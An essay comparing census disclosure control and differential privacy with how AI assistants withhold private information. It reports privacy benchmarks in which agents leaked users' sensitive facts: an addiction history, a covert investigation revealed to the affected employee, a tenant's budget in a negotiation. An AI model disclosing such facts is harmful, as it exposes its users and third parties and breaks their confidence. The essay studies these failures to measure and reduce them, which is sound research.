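# Setting the balance between helpfulness and withholding information in AI assistants: what statistical agencies learned

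## What statistical agencies and AI assistants withhold, and why

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that answers questions and carries out tasks described in ordinary language. An assistant that can also act for its user, by sending email or filling in forms, is usually called an agent. Assistants and agents often hold information that they should not share with everyone, such as a user's medical history, a company's private instructions, or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Withholding this information protects people but makes the assistant less useful, so the company that trains the assistant has to decide how much usefulness to give up.

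National statistical agencies have faced a similar decision for decades. They collect facts about people and businesses under a promise of confidentiality, then publish totals that governments, firms and researchers rely on. Every total contains some information about those it covers. Disclosure control, called "disclosure avoidance" in the United States, is the set of methods that keep published statistics from revealing facts about an identifiable person or business.

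### The double duty of a statistical agency

The US Census Bureau tries to count every resident of the country once a decade. In 2020 it counted more than 331 million people in more than 140 million housing units. According to the bureau's handbook for data users, *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census* (2021), the count determines how many seats in Congress each state receives and helps guide how hundreds of billions of dollars in federal funding are allocated. Many states also use it to draw their electoral districts.

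*Title 13* of the U.S. Code governs this work. Section 7 allows the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes the Bureau, to publish census reports. Section 8 allows the Secretary to supply outsiders with tabulations that do not disclose what any particular respondent reported. Section 9 bars any publication from which a reader could identify the data of a particular person or establishment, and bars officials from using the answers for anything except statistics. Under section 214, which the U.S. Census Bureau's *Title 13* page reproduces, an employee who breaks the rule faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $5,000, or both.

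These sections allow publication but require secrecy. The requirement to publish comes from other sources, including a government-wide directive cited in the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026). The directive requires statistical agencies to release timely and relevant statistics while ensuring accuracy and confidentiality. Section 9 does not specify how confident a reader must be before a person counts as identified, so the agency has to decide that itself.

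The two duties also depend on each other. Research inside and outside the Bureau has found that worries about privacy and confidentiality are among the most common reasons people give for not wanting to answer surveys and censuses. If the Bureau had a reputation for leaking people's answers, it would collect worse data.

A table of totals can reveal one person's answer. In the handbook's example, a man called Bob is the only resident of his census block, the smallest area for which the Bureau publishes counts. He reported his race as "Some Other Race Alone". If the Bureau published exact figures, anyone who knew his address could look up the block, find a single person in that category, and learn his answer. A stranger who knows only that Bob lives in Montana, where 89.4 percent of people in 2010 reported "White Alone", can also make a confident guess about his race, but could do so even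 if Bob had never filled in the form. The Bureau counts the lookup as a breach because it works only if Bob took part, but it does not count the guess, because the purpose of a census is to let people learn about groups.

### Suppression, coarsening and noise

Agencies have a few ways to make a table less revealing. Suppression means leaving a value out. Coarsening means giving a less detailed value, such as a range, a rounded figure or a total for a larger area. Noise infusion means changing the data by random amounts before publication. The table below applies each method to the number of residents under 18 in five imaginary blocks. The true and noisy counts come from the U.S. Census Bureau handbook. The suppression column leaves out every count below five, and the coarsening column gives ranges of ten.

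| Block | True count | Suppression | Coarsening | Noise infusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 20–29 | 25 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 20–29 | 17 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 10–19 | 12 |
| 4 | 1 | withheld | 0–9 | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | withheld | 0–9 | 1 |

The minus one in block 4 is an intermediate result. The Bureau's software replaces it in a later step because final counts may not be negative. The noisy counts for blocks 1 and 5 happen to be exact, but a reader who sees only the noisy column cannot tell. The noisy counts add up to 54 and the true total is 57, an error of about 5 percent, while block 2 alone is off by 15 percent. Because the percentage error is smaller for combined blocks, the Bureau advises people to combine blocks before using the figures.

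Noise infusion includes record swapping and synthetic data as well as adding and subtracting, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), published in August 2026. A month earlier, Mather's *What Does "Coarsening" Look Like?* (2026) had still listed the status of swapping as an open question. Swapping exchanges the location labels of similar households in nearby areas. *Disclosure Avoidance in the 2020 Census*, from the research organisation Population Reference Bureau (PRB), recounts a well-known case in which the Census Bureau swapped the 2010 record of a white couple living on Liberty Island in New York with that of an Asian household. Synthetic data are artificial records that a statistical model generates to resemble the real ones.

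### Differential privacy and epsilon

An agency that adds noise has to decide how much. Differential privacy, the framework the Bureau adopted for the 2020 census, ties that decision to a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change the probability of any published result. In its basic form the limit reads:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

D and D′ are two versions of the confidential data that differ only in one person's record. M is the procedure that adds noise and publishes the results, S is any set of results that M might produce, e is the constant equal to about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is the privacy-loss budget. The inequality must hold for every S and every such pair of datasets, including when D and D′ are swapped.

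At an epsilon of zero, the two probabilities have to be equal, so the published figures don't depend on anyone's record, which makes them completely safe but useless. At an epsilon of 1, a change in Bob's answer can make a given result at most 2.7 times as likely, and at an epsilon of 3, at most about 20 times as likely.

Those multipliers limit how much a snoop can learn from published figures. If a snoop already knows everyone else's answers and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Bob gave a certain answer, figures published at an epsilon of 1 can justify raising that estimate to 23 percent at most. At an epsilon of 3, the limit is 69 percent. A higher epsilon means less noise and more accurate data, but a weaker guarantee of privacy. The mathematics doesn't determine which value to use. The U.S. Census Bureau handbook describes that choice as a policy decision that must account for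 both the Bureau's legal obligations and what data users say they need.

The guarantee covers only what Bob's own record adds. Someone can still make the guess from the Montana figures at any useful epsilon, as the method's designers intended.

### What an assistant may have to withhold

AI companies have a pair of aims much like the Bureau's. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, directs the assistant to answer a request unless its "chain of command" requires a refusal. The chain ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the operator (the business that deploys the assistant), and then the user's. This version dates from October 2025. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), an online tracker, records an October 2026 revision that reorganised the guidance around five values, including faithfulness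 to human intent and harm minimization, so the two aims can still conflict.

Among the things an AI assistant may withhold, personal facts about users or third parties are most like what a census bureau protects. An agent with access to someone's mailbox and calendar will come across diagnoses, salaries and family quarrels while doing ordinary errands. In *PrivacyFlow*, Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built with the OpenClaw software through 39 sequences of office and household tasks and found 87 privacy failures over 240 steps. When asked to share volunteers' details with a food bank coordinator, the agent included a history of addiction recovery. When scheduling a meeting at which an employee would lose their job, it revealed a covert investigation to that employee. The test was small and covered a single agent, so the failure rate may not carry over to other products.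 The agent completed the task on 67 of the 87 steps where failures occurred, so a user who checked only whether the job got done would have missed those failures.

An operator's confidential instructions differ because they protect a business, and the information is often withheld from the user. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop tells its assistant not to bring up competitors' products. In another, a tutoring service tells its assistant to give a student hints but not the solution, a restriction that serves the student. The wording of such instructions can also be sensitive, because a user who has read a safeguard may find it easier to get around. OpenAI does not publish the system instructions for its own products, for reasons that include security and misuse, according to *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guidance page from the University of California, San Francisco.

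AI assistants also withhold hazardous knowledge, such as how to build a bomb. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that an earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec grouped "informational hazards and sensitive personal data" together as restricted content. The assistant could still rework such material, for instance by translating it, if the user had supplied it.

The grouping makes sense for the company, because the assistant has to withhold something in both cases, but it obscures a large difference for anyone hoping to borrow the agencies' methods. A recipe for an explosive is a general fact about the world, not about any particular person. Differential privacy lets such facts through by design, and removing any one person's record from the data would leave the recipe just as dangerous. The agencies' experience therefore applies most directly to personal facts and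 less to an operator's instructions. For hazardous knowledge, it can help with weighing a risk against a use and defending the result, but the formula above offers no protection.

### Contextual integrity

A census answer is confidential toward everyone outside the agency, but for most personal facts, confidentiality depends on who would receive them. For example, a patient tells a doctor things that an employer should not know. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum built a theory of privacy, called contextual integrity, on this observation in 2004. Under this theory, an information flow is appropriate when it fits the norms of its setting. Five parameters describe the flow: the sender, the recipient, the data subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information passes).

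Suppose a user asks an agent to book a clinic visit for Tuesday morning and to tell the user's employer about the absence. The agent knows the same facts when it writes to the clinic as when it writes to the employer.

| Parameter | Message to the clinic | Message to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The agent, for the user | The agent, for the user |
| Recipient | The clinic's booking desk | The user's manager |
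| Data subject | The user | The user |
| Type of information | Symptoms, date of birth, insurance number | Hours of absence |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for treatment | As notice, under workplace rules |

The symptoms belong in the message to the clinic, which may need them to pick the right doctor, but including them in the message to the manager would be a leak.

Staab and colleagues describe how such leaks typically arise, which the clinic visit can illustrate. The agent may state the protected fact outright, or give more detail than the task needs, by naming the illness in the email. It may use a channel that too many people can see, by putting the reason for the visit in a calendar entry open to the whole office. Or it may leave out the illness but give the address of a clinic that treats only one condition, which lets the manager work it out. This last kind of leak is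 hard to catch with a filter that scans outgoing messages, because the protected fact appears nowhere in them. US agencies call this problem the mosaic effect. Under federal guidance, they should consider before releasing anything whether it could identify someone when combined with data that is already public.

Contextual integrity helps organise the questions but doesn't supply the norms, which vary from case to case. For example, some employers require a doctor's note, and some users would be glad for a sympathetic manager to know about their health. Staab and colleagues argue that the agent has to reason through each case because no rule written in advance can cover every combination of circumstances. This approach relies heavily on the agent's judgement, which failed on roughly a third of the steps in their own trial.

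### Where the comparison fails

An agency publishes to everyone at once. It cannot know why a given reader wants a table, and it cannot take the table back, so it has to prepare for the best-informed and worst-intentioned reader it can imagine. *Microdata*, a chapter of a European handbook on disclosure control, describes how statistical institutes release files of individual records in two versions. A public-use file is protected only by changes to the data. A research-use file is a partial exception to publishing for everyone. It contains more detail, but researchers receive it only under a licence or access agreement, and the institute may accept a higher risk because it trusts them more.

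An assistant's position is normally closer to research use, because it answers one recipient at a time and often knows what the answer is for. It can give the clinic everything and the manager almost nothing, which no published table can do. But what it knows about the purpose is weaker assurance than a licence. A safety engineer and an arsonist may type the same question, and a user can lie about why they are asking. Under OpenAI's document, the assistant should assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous.

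Agencies also know in advance what they will release. For the 2020 redistricting files, which states use to draw electoral districts, the Census Bureau first fixed the list of tables and then worked out the noise for more than 16 billion cells, 2,016 for each of about 8 million blocks. An assistant gets questions one at a time, in whatever order and wording its users choose.

An AI assistant can also disclose information through its actions. OpenAI lists web requests that contain sensitive user data among the side effects an agent should keep to a minimum. In its example, a user wants to know whether they qualify for a tax credit and mentions their income and Social Security number. The agent finds a web page that recommends an instant check, with a link that contains both figures. Opening the link would send them to a stranger, so the agent should look for an official source instead. Disclosure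 control at a statistical agency concerns what readers can learn from a publication, whereas an agent can disclose information before it gives an answer.

### US practice from 1980 to 2026

- **1980:** The Census Bureau withholds whole tables for areas with few people or households, as it had in 1970.
- **1990:** The Bureau begins to swap household records between nearby areas, and does so again in 2000 and 2010.
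- **2008:** The Bureau publishes the world's first differentially private dataset, in OnTheMap, an application that links data on employers and employees.
- **2020:** Differential privacy replaces swapping as the main protection for the census.
- **2026:** The Department of Commerce bans noise infusion in new Census Bureau statistics and makes coarsening the preferred method.

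## Deciding what to protect and measuring the risk of disclosure

### Describing the snoop

An agency can judge how risky a table is only after deciding which facts to protect, who might seek them, and what that person already knows. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) advises agencies to write down a "disclosure scenario", which states what information a snoop is likely to have and how the snoop would use it to identify someone.

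There are two main disclosure scenarios for data about people. In the first, a nosy neighbour knows a lot about one or two people and looks for them in the published records. In the second, a snoop has a register with the names and addresses of a large population, plus details such as age and sex, and matches those details against the published records. Matching works less well if the register is out of date or uses different categories from the published records, so whether a file is safe can depend on which register the snoop has.

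Agencies usually treat every fact that is not already public as confidential. The developer of an AI assistant has to list which facts to keep from which recipients, because the symptoms in the clinic example should be kept from the manager but not from the clinic. The manager also knows more than a stranger would, such as the user's normal hours and how often they have been away lately.

### Identity, attributes and inference

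Statisticians distinguish two kinds of disclosure. In an identity disclosure, someone works out which record belongs to a particular person. In an attribute disclosure, someone learns a fact about a person, possibly without finding that person's record. For example, if a table shows that both men in their seventies on a block live alone, a reader who knows either man learns this about him without knowing which record is his.

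Identity disclosure matters less for an assistant, because a manager who gets an email about an employee already knows who it is about. The danger is usually that the assistant will reveal a new fact about a known person. Identity disclosure matters more when an agent summarises anonymous complaints, because one telling detail can reveal who wrote a complaint.

Readers can also infer a fact about someone from a general pattern, as with the guess about Bob's race from the figures for Montana. Agencies do not usually count this as a breach, but an influential 1977 definition by the statistician Tore Dalenius did. He proposed that a disclosure happens whenever published statistics let someone determine a fact about a person more accurately than they could without them. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* illustrates the problem with this definition using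 a 1950s study of 187,866 American men that linked smoking to death from lung cancer. An insurer can use that result to charge a young smoker more today, so it has learned something about him from the study, although the data were collected decades before his birth. To prevent this inference, the researchers would have had to hide the link between smoking and cancer.

Differential privacy avoids this problem because it limits only what a person's own record adds. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) uses an imaginary respondent called Jessie to compare what a snoop would conclude from a publication that uses her record and from one that doesn't. The snoop starts with the same beliefs in both cases, so any difference in the conclusions comes from Jessie's data.

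This comparison defines what the agency is responsible for, but people can still be harmed, as the smoker is by the higher premium. A similar distinction applies between an assistant's general knowledge and its user's data. If a manager asks a chatbot why people usually take a morning off, the answer "medical appointments" would be the same for any employee. If an employee's own agent gives that answer after reading the employee's calendar, it has disclosed information about that employee.

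### Rebuilding the 2010 census from its tables

The US Census Bureau tested whether someone with a register could identify people in its 2010 publications. That year, it had protected individual records more strictly than tables of totals. It released records for only a 10 percent sample of people and identified no area in them with fewer than 100,000 residents. But it published tables for single census blocks, some with only one resident, and apart from aggregating the data, it protected them only by swapping some household records. The Bureau assumed that totals revealed less than records. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption by reconstructing individual records from the totals.

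The researchers used 34 of the 180 sets of tables. Each total is a sum over the people in an area, so it is an equation that the missing records must satisfy. For one block in Yankton, South Dakota, anyone could reconstruct the record by hand. One table shows that the block's only resident is white, another that he is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he is not Hispanic. Together they give a full record that appears in none of the tables. For larger blocks, the researchers used optimisation software to find a set of records that fitted every total.

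A set of records can fit the tables and still be wrong. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions were possible, each assigning different identities. Abowd and colleagues calculated how far two valid reconstructions of the same block could differ. In 70 percent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set of records fits the tables. Nationally, at most 20.1 percent of the rebuilt records can differ from the confidential file behind the tables. These results use 38 age groups (single years up to 21, then wider bands). The tables fix everyone's sex and age group, so only race and Hispanic origin can be wrong.

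The confidential file already contained the swapped households, so even a perfect reconstruction could be wrong about a real person. When the researchers compared the reconstructed records with people's original answers, 91.9 percent agreed on block, sex, age group, race and Hispanic origin. When they used exact age instead of age group, 46.6 percent agreed. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, where the Bureau had concentrated its swapping, 74 percent agreed using age groups.

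The rebuilt records had no names, so the researchers matched each record on block, sex and age to a file of named people, then copied its race and Hispanic origin to the matching name. They counted a match as confirmed if the named person's real census answers agreed on every item.

They did this with two files. The first combined data bought from four commercial suppliers around 2010. They matched 166 million people and confirmed 68 million of the matches, or 41 percent. The second took each person's identity, block, sex and age from the census, to represent a snoop with excellent information. This time they matched 268 million people and confirmed 209 million, or 78 percent. Better background information tripled the number of confirmed matches, although the published tables were the same.

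### How many matches chance would produce

John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, called an early version of these results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming", according to the blog post *shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021). Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) disagreed in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*. By then, the Bureau had reported that 46.48 percent of its rebuilt records matched a real person on block, exact age, sex, race and Hispanic origin, but it had not calculated how many matches random guessing would produce.

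Ruggles and Van Riper simulated 10,000 blocks of realistic sizes and filled them with people of random age and sex. They then drew 10,000 more combinations of age and sex and looked for each one in every block. They found a match 52.6 percent of the time. They also estimated that anyone who assigns all the residents of a block its most common race and ethnicity will be right about 77.8 percent of people. Together these give the share of matches to expect by chance:

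0.526 × 0.778 ≈ 0.409

The Bureau's 46.48 percent was not much better than this 40.9 percent.

Ruggles and Van Riper's simulation probably overstates how often random guesses match by chance, because several guesses could match the same simulated resident, whereas Abowd and colleagues used each real record only once. Chance also explains much less in small blocks. In blocks with fewer than ten people, the random guesses got age and sex right 2.6 percent of the time, while the Bureau's rebuilt records matched on age, sex, race and ethnicity just over 20 percent of the time.

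In the Bureau's full study, Abowd and colleagues included the kind of baseline the Bureau's critics had asked for. They compared their results with two ways of guessing race and Hispanic origin. One assigns everyone the most common combination on their block, and the other guesses at random in proportion to the block's make-up. On a block with nine white residents and one Asian resident, always guessing the most common race is wrong only for the Asian resident.

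For each method, the table gives the percentage of matches that were correct and had the right race and Hispanic origin. "Distinctive people" are those who differ from the most common race and ethnicity on their block, are the only person there of their sex and age group, and live on a block with only one possible reconstruction.

| Method | Everyone, commercial file | Everyone, census-quality file | Distinctive people, commercial file | Distinctive people, census-quality file |
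|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 41.2 | 77.9 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| Most common on the block | 45.9 | 76.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Random, in proportion | 39.9 | 66.3 | 20.9 | 20.2 |

The critics were right about the population as a whole, since guessing the most common race and ethnicity did about as well as the reconstruction, and slightly better with the commercial file. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* calls such guessing a "non-attack", because census tables are supposed to let readers infer the majority race of a block.

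But for distinctive people, the reconstruction was right about 95 percent of the time, and guessing mostly failed. If one of these people had not been in the census, the tables would have contained no record for a snoop to match. This is strong evidence of a breach, though it covers far fewer people than the headline figures. With the census-quality file, the group has 3.4 million people. The researchers matched 2.4 million of them and confirmed 2.3 million. With the commercial file, they confirmed 560,000.

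The group is deliberately narrow, covering the 23.8 million people who live in blocks of fewer than 100 residents and differ from the majority there. More than half of the matches for these people were right, at least 32.6 percentage points more than proportional guessing would get right.

A baseline can also show whether a protection works. The researchers ran the 2010 answers through the differentially private system built for the 2020 census and repeated the attack. This time they were correct for about 22 percent of the distinctive people they matched, roughly the accuracy of guessing at random in proportion to how common each answer is.

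Reports of disclosure risk should therefore include what a snoop could have guessed anyway, with separate results for people about whom the obvious guess is wrong. A single national average hid the Bureau's best evidence and, without a baseline, made the attack look far more powerful than it was.

A baseline cannot measure how much harm a breach does. Ruggles and Van Riper argue that the census asks for little sensitive information and that a snoop could often find it in voter or property records. According to *It's None of Their Damn Business*, there is no documented case of anyone outside the Bureau using census data to reveal an identified person's answers. Abowd and colleagues respond that other tables could expose same-sex marriages, adopted children or tenants who exceed the occupancy limit in their lease. Their claim is plausible, but they did not try to reconstruct any of this information.

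### How researchers test agents for leaks

Leakage tests for AI assistants usually put a model in an invented situation, give it private facts and a task, and check which facts it reveals. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) traces this work back to two tests from 2024. ConfAIde used situations described only in text, and showed that language models revealed private information where people would not. PrivacyLens tested agents that use tools, and showed that a model could recognise a privacy norm when asked about it, then break it while carrying out a user's instructions. In both tests, software or another language model decided whether a particular reply leaked private information, and neither test came with human judgements on this.

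Tamber and colleagues had three language models write the scenarios for their own test. Starting from a random first name, a model generates a user, a short story, an instruction for the agent, and two lists of facts, one of sensitive facts and one of facts the task requires. It then writes the material the agent will read, such as emails, calendar entries and stored memories, and scatters facts from both lists through it.

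The researchers next ran a basic agent on each scenario and kept only those in which it leaked information. This makes the test harder, but the leak rates come from scenarios already known to cause leaks, so they are weak evidence of how often agents leak in everyday use.

They then recruited 599 people online to decide what counted as a leak. Each annotator read the story, the instruction and two possible replies, marked whether each reply leaked sensitive information or left out something the task needed, and explained why. After removing poor-quality work, the researchers had 3,516 sets of judgements on 1,350 pairs of replies.

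Two annotators who judged the same reply agreed about whether it leaked 78.4 percent of the time. Some of that agreement is luck. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa removes it, much as a baseline removes lucky matches from the census experiment:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The kappa for leaks was 0.558, which implies that annotators would have agreed about 51 percent of the time by chance. For omissions, raw agreement was almost as high, at 75.8 percent, but kappa was only 0.12. Annotators marked few replies as leaving anything out, so they would have agreed on most replies by chance.

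In roughly one comparison out of five, the annotators disagreed about whether a reply leaked private information. Some of this may be carelessness, but people also have different ideas about privacy, and a majority vote hides that difference. The annotators were also judging on behalf of invented users, so no one could ask those users what they wanted.

Human judgement is expensive, so researchers often use language models to score new replies. Tamber and colleagues carefully labelled 60 replies themselves and compared four model judges against those labels. On leaks, the judges' average agreement with the labels (kappa) was 0.45, compared with 0.62 for the annotators' majority vote. The judges' average rose to 0.54 when they were given the annotators' comments on a different reply to the same task.

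Two model judges, guided by human comments, then scored several assistants on 200 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 leaked in 23.3 percent of its replies, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in 34.1 percent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 41.4 percent. Adding privacy instructions to the prompt lowered these rates to 14.5, 22.8 and 30.3 percent. Newer models have since replaced all three. The judges disagreed with careful human labels often enough that a gap of a few points between two models means little. The test also scores omissions, so an assistant cannot do well just by saying nothing.

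### When the recipient wants the information

A landlord, an insurer or a seller may have a reason to dig for private facts. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this situation. An agent negotiates for its user, for example over rent. It has some facts that it needs to share and others that would help the other side, such as the most the user can afford. A second language model plays the opponent and sees only the conversation, not the user's file. After the agent replies, the opponent lists its guesses about the user's private facts, and a third model compares them with the true facts.

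Each private fact has a weight from 1 to 3, depending on how much damage its disclosure would do. The leakage score is:

L = Σ(w × s) / Σw

Here w is the weight of a fact and s is how much of it the opponent recovered, scored as 0 (nothing), 0.33, 0.67 or 1 (all of it). Suppose the user's maximum rent has a weight of 3, their moving deadline 2 and their reason for moving 1. If the opponent narrows the maximum rent to a range that scores 0.67, learns the exact deadline and finds out nothing about the reason, the score is (3 × 0.67 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 6, or about 67 percent.

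An opponent can work out facts that the agent never states, like the manager who sees a specialist clinic's address. Huang and colleagues trained a small model with and without the opponent's inferences. When they left the inferences out and scored the model's replies directly against the list of private facts, its leakage was 22.6 percentage points higher.

Without special training, Claude Opus 4.8 had a leakage score of 11 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 19 percent. Three smaller models scored between 37 and 58 percent. In a rental negotiation, GPT-5.5 disclosed the user's budget and lease constraints. Even agents trained to resist sometimes made a reasonable request and supported it with a private fact nobody had asked for.

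These scores average four attempts by the opponent to work out the private facts from each reply. For one trained model, each attempt scored between 25.5 and 26.1 percent on average, but missed facts that others found. Together, the four attempts recovered 26 to 39 percent more facts than any one alone. A persistent landlord may therefore learn more than the average score suggests.

GPT-5.5's score of 19 percent here is not comparable with its 23 percent in the test by Tamber and colleagues, because the first is a weighted share of private facts and the second is the share of replies containing any leak. The main results of Huang and colleagues do not include the same conversations with a neutral recipient, so they cannot show how much leakage the opponent's hostility adds. They do show that the risk depends on what the recipient can infer and how hard the recipient tries.

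### What the recipient could have guessed

An opponent can guess some private facts without seeing the user's file. For example, a landlord who assumes that a tenant could pay slightly more than they offer will often be right, whatever the agent writes. In their main results, Huang and colleagues do not report how many facts the opponent would guess without reading the agent's reply, so some of the leakage may be lucky guesses.

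An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 100 users each take a morning off for a private reason, and each user's agent tells their manager about the absence. Seventy users have a medical appointment, and the other 30 have job interviews, court dates and the like. A model playing the manager guesses each user's reason twice, first from the dates and times alone and then after reading the agent's message. Its first guess is always a medical appointment.

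| Real reason | Users | Correct from the times alone | Correct after the agent's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical appointment | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Something else | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 80 |

The manager could have guessed 70 percent of the private reasons without the messages and learned 80 percent with them, so the messages added only 10 percentage points. Without that baseline, the test result would be 80 percent. The 10-point average is also misleading, because all ten cases come from the 30 users whose reason was unusual. The messages revealed the secrets of a third of those users, perhaps including someone who was interviewing for another job. As in the census, the obvious guess is wrong about the people with the most to lose from a leak, so they would have been protected if the manager had only been able to guess.

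The Bureau's baseline, a hypothetical table made without one person's record, does not transfer exactly to agents, because an agent without its user's data would have nothing to send. The closest equivalent is a message that contains only what the task requires, which in this example is the time of the absence. Deciding what each task requires can be hard. The annotators recruited by Tamber and colleagues, who did not see all the material the agent had read, agreed about omissions only slightly more often than expected by chance.

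The tester also has to decide what the recipient knows at the start. A manager who remembers that the same employee was away for three earlier clinic visits will make better guesses before reading the message, but may also learn more from a small clue in it. Running the test with both a poorly informed and a well-informed recipient would show the range of results, as the Bureau's two files did.

Counting correct guesses also misses changes in confidence. The managers of the 70 users with medical appointments were right both times, so the table shows no leak for them. But if an agent's message mentions a clinic, the manager's confidence rises from 70 percent to near certainty. Testers can detect this by asking the recipient to give a probability with each guess.

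## Measuring what withholding costs the user

Disclosure control makes data less accurate, less detailed, or both. To judge whether the protection is worth the loss, an agency has to measure utility, or how well the released data serves a user's purpose. For general measures, the agency compares the protected data with the original, regardless of how the data will be used. For use-specific measures, it repeats a real task with both versions and checks whether the result changes.

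### General and use-specific measures

A common general measure is the mean absolute error:

MAE = Σ|x − z| / n

Here x is an original count, z is the protected count and n is the number of counts. In the five imaginary blocks from the census handbook, the noisy counts of children were off by 0, 3, 2, 2 and 0, so the mean absolute error is 7 / 5, or 1.4 children. The root mean square error is the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors more weight. For the same blocks it is about 1.8 children.

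Other general measures compare whole distributions, such as the share of people in each age group before and after protection. One adds up the differences between the shares and halves the total. The result is the proportion of people who would have to change groups for the two distributions to match.

Agencies use general measures of information loss because they cannot list everything people will do with a file. *Measuring Utility and Information Loss*, a chapter of a practical guide to disclosure control, adds that users' needs conflict, as when one needs detailed geography and another exact ages. The agency can release only one version, because a reader with several could compare them and undo the protection.

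A file can do well on a general measure and still mislead people. In the guide's worked example, protection raised the average income in a sample file by only 2 percent, from 480 to 490, but nearly doubled the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 100, from 34 to 67. Anyone who checked only the average would have thought the file was fine. The guide also estimates that wages rise by about 2.1 percent with each extra year of education in the original data, but by about 1.4 percent in the protected data.

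Estimates from a survey sample are uncertain to begin with, so a small change may not matter. Alan Karr and colleagues proposed a measure in 2006 that takes this into account by comparing confidence intervals, the ranges that statisticians report around their estimates:

Overlap = ½ × (w_shared / w_original + w_shared / w_protected)

Each w is the width of a range, and w_shared is the width of the part that both ranges cover. If the original range is 2 to 6 percent and the protected range is 4 to 12 percent, they share 4 to 6 percent. The overlap is ½ × (2/4 + 2/8), or 0.375, compared with 1 for identical ranges.

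In *Benchmarking the Effect of Cell Adjustment on Tabular Outputs*, Williamson complained that the usual assessments lacked rigour and had little to do with what users would notice. He proposed testing a fixed set of benchmark counts that represent different populations and places, along with the rates people calculate from those counts.

### Repeating published research on protected data

Elliot and Purdam (2003), in *A Case Study of the Impact of Statistical Disclosure Control*, distinguished two kinds of loss. Data loses analytical completeness when researchers can no longer do an analysis, for example because the file does not say which district people live in. It loses analytical validity when they can still do the analysis but reach a different conclusion than they would have from the original data. Elliot and Purdam considered the loss of validity more insidious. Researchers can see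 that a file has no districts, but they may not discover that a result is wrong.

To measure completeness, they wrote to researchers who had published work using a sample of individual records from the 1991 UK census. They described 29 ways of making the file less detailed and asked how each would have affected the published analysis. Twenty-three researchers replied. All would have lost something from at least one change, and more than 60 percent said that four or more changes would have severely affected their work.

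The amount of coarsening mattered a great deal for age. If the file had given ages in five-year bands, 61 percent of the authors would have noticed no effect, compared with only 22 percent for ten-year bands. For ethnicity, the authors split into two groups, so an average would describe few of them. Cutting ten categories to four would have made no difference to 52 percent, but 35 percent, mostly those studying ethnicity, said it would have done severe damage.

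The survey was small, and some of its results are odd. Respondents rated a file that named only the four countries of the UK as slightly more useful than one that named its twelve regions. That can't be right, because anyone who knows the region also knows the country. The survey also left out people who had never published from the file because they already found it too coarse to use.

To measure validity, Elliot and Purdam had ten of the published studies repeated on four versions of the file. One version suppressed risky values, one used post-randomisation, one combined the two methods, and one was left unprotected as a control. Post-randomisation is a form of noise infusion that changes values at random with fixed probabilities. The table shows how many of the ten studies changed. A moderate change usually meant a shift of emphasis, and a severe one meant many of the conclusions no longer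 held.

| Version of the file | No change | Moderate change | Severe change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected copy | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Suppression | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Post-randomisation | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The researchers had set the post-randomisation to preserve each variable's distribution. A general measure applied to one variable at a time would therefore have shown almost no loss, yet the results of eight of the ten studies changed. Random changes to individual records preserve the totals but break the links between variables, such as a person's job and their health, and most research studies those links.

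Ten studies are too few to rank the methods reliably. Most of the original researchers didn't have time to repeat their work four times, so Elliot and Purdam did much of it themselves and had to leave out studies they could not reproduce. In a journal article with the same title, Purdam and Elliot (2007) still concluded that checking data quality should be a central part of disclosure control.

### Redrawing electoral districts with the 2020 method

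The US Census Bureau ran successive versions of its new differentially private method on the 2010 census responses and released the output as test data. Outsiders could repeat their analyses on it and compare the results with those from the 2010 tables.

*The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact* (Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) tested how differential privacy affects electoral districts. US courts require a state's congressional districts to have populations as nearly equal as practicable, and states must use census figures to show that they do. The researchers measured inequality as the largest gap between any district's population and the average district population, divided by that average. They used a computer to draw 10,000 realistic maps of Pennsylvania's 18 districts from the April 2021 test data, all with a gap of at most 0.1 percent. When they measured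 the same maps with the 2010 census tables, 9,915 exceeded that limit.

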